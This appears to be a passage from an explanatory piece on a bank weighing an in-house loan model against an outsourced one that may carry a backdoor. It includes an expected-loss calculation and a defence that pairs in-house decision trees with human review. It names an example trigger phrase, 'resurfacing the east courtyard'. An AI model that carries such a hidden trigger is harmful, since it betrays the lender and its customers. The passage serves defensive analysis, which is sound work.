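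In-house training is the better choice when the model is small, the organisation has its own data, and its staff can read the whole training program. It is also better when the data is too sensitive to share with several companies. Buying from several providers makes more sense when the model is too expensive to train in-house, as frontier models are for almost everyone, and when the answers are easy to compare, as loan decisions are.

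An outsourced model can also be accurate enough to justify the risk of a backdoor. Suppose the bank lends $1 billion a year and loses half the value of each loan that defaults. If the default rate is 0.1 percentage points higher with its own model than with Snoogle's, the bank loses an extra $500,000 a year. If there is a 2% chance each year that a backdoor in Snoogle's model costs the bank $10 million, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. On these figures, the bank should hire Snoogle, unless it could not survive a $10 million loss.

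The bank can also combine the two approaches. Snoogle's language model could read the applications, while the bank trains its own decision trees on income, debts and repayment history alone. The loan's purpose isn't an input to the trees, so "resurfacing the east courtyard" can't affect them. If the language model approves an applicant whom the trees would refuse, an employee can look at the application before the bank pays out the loan.
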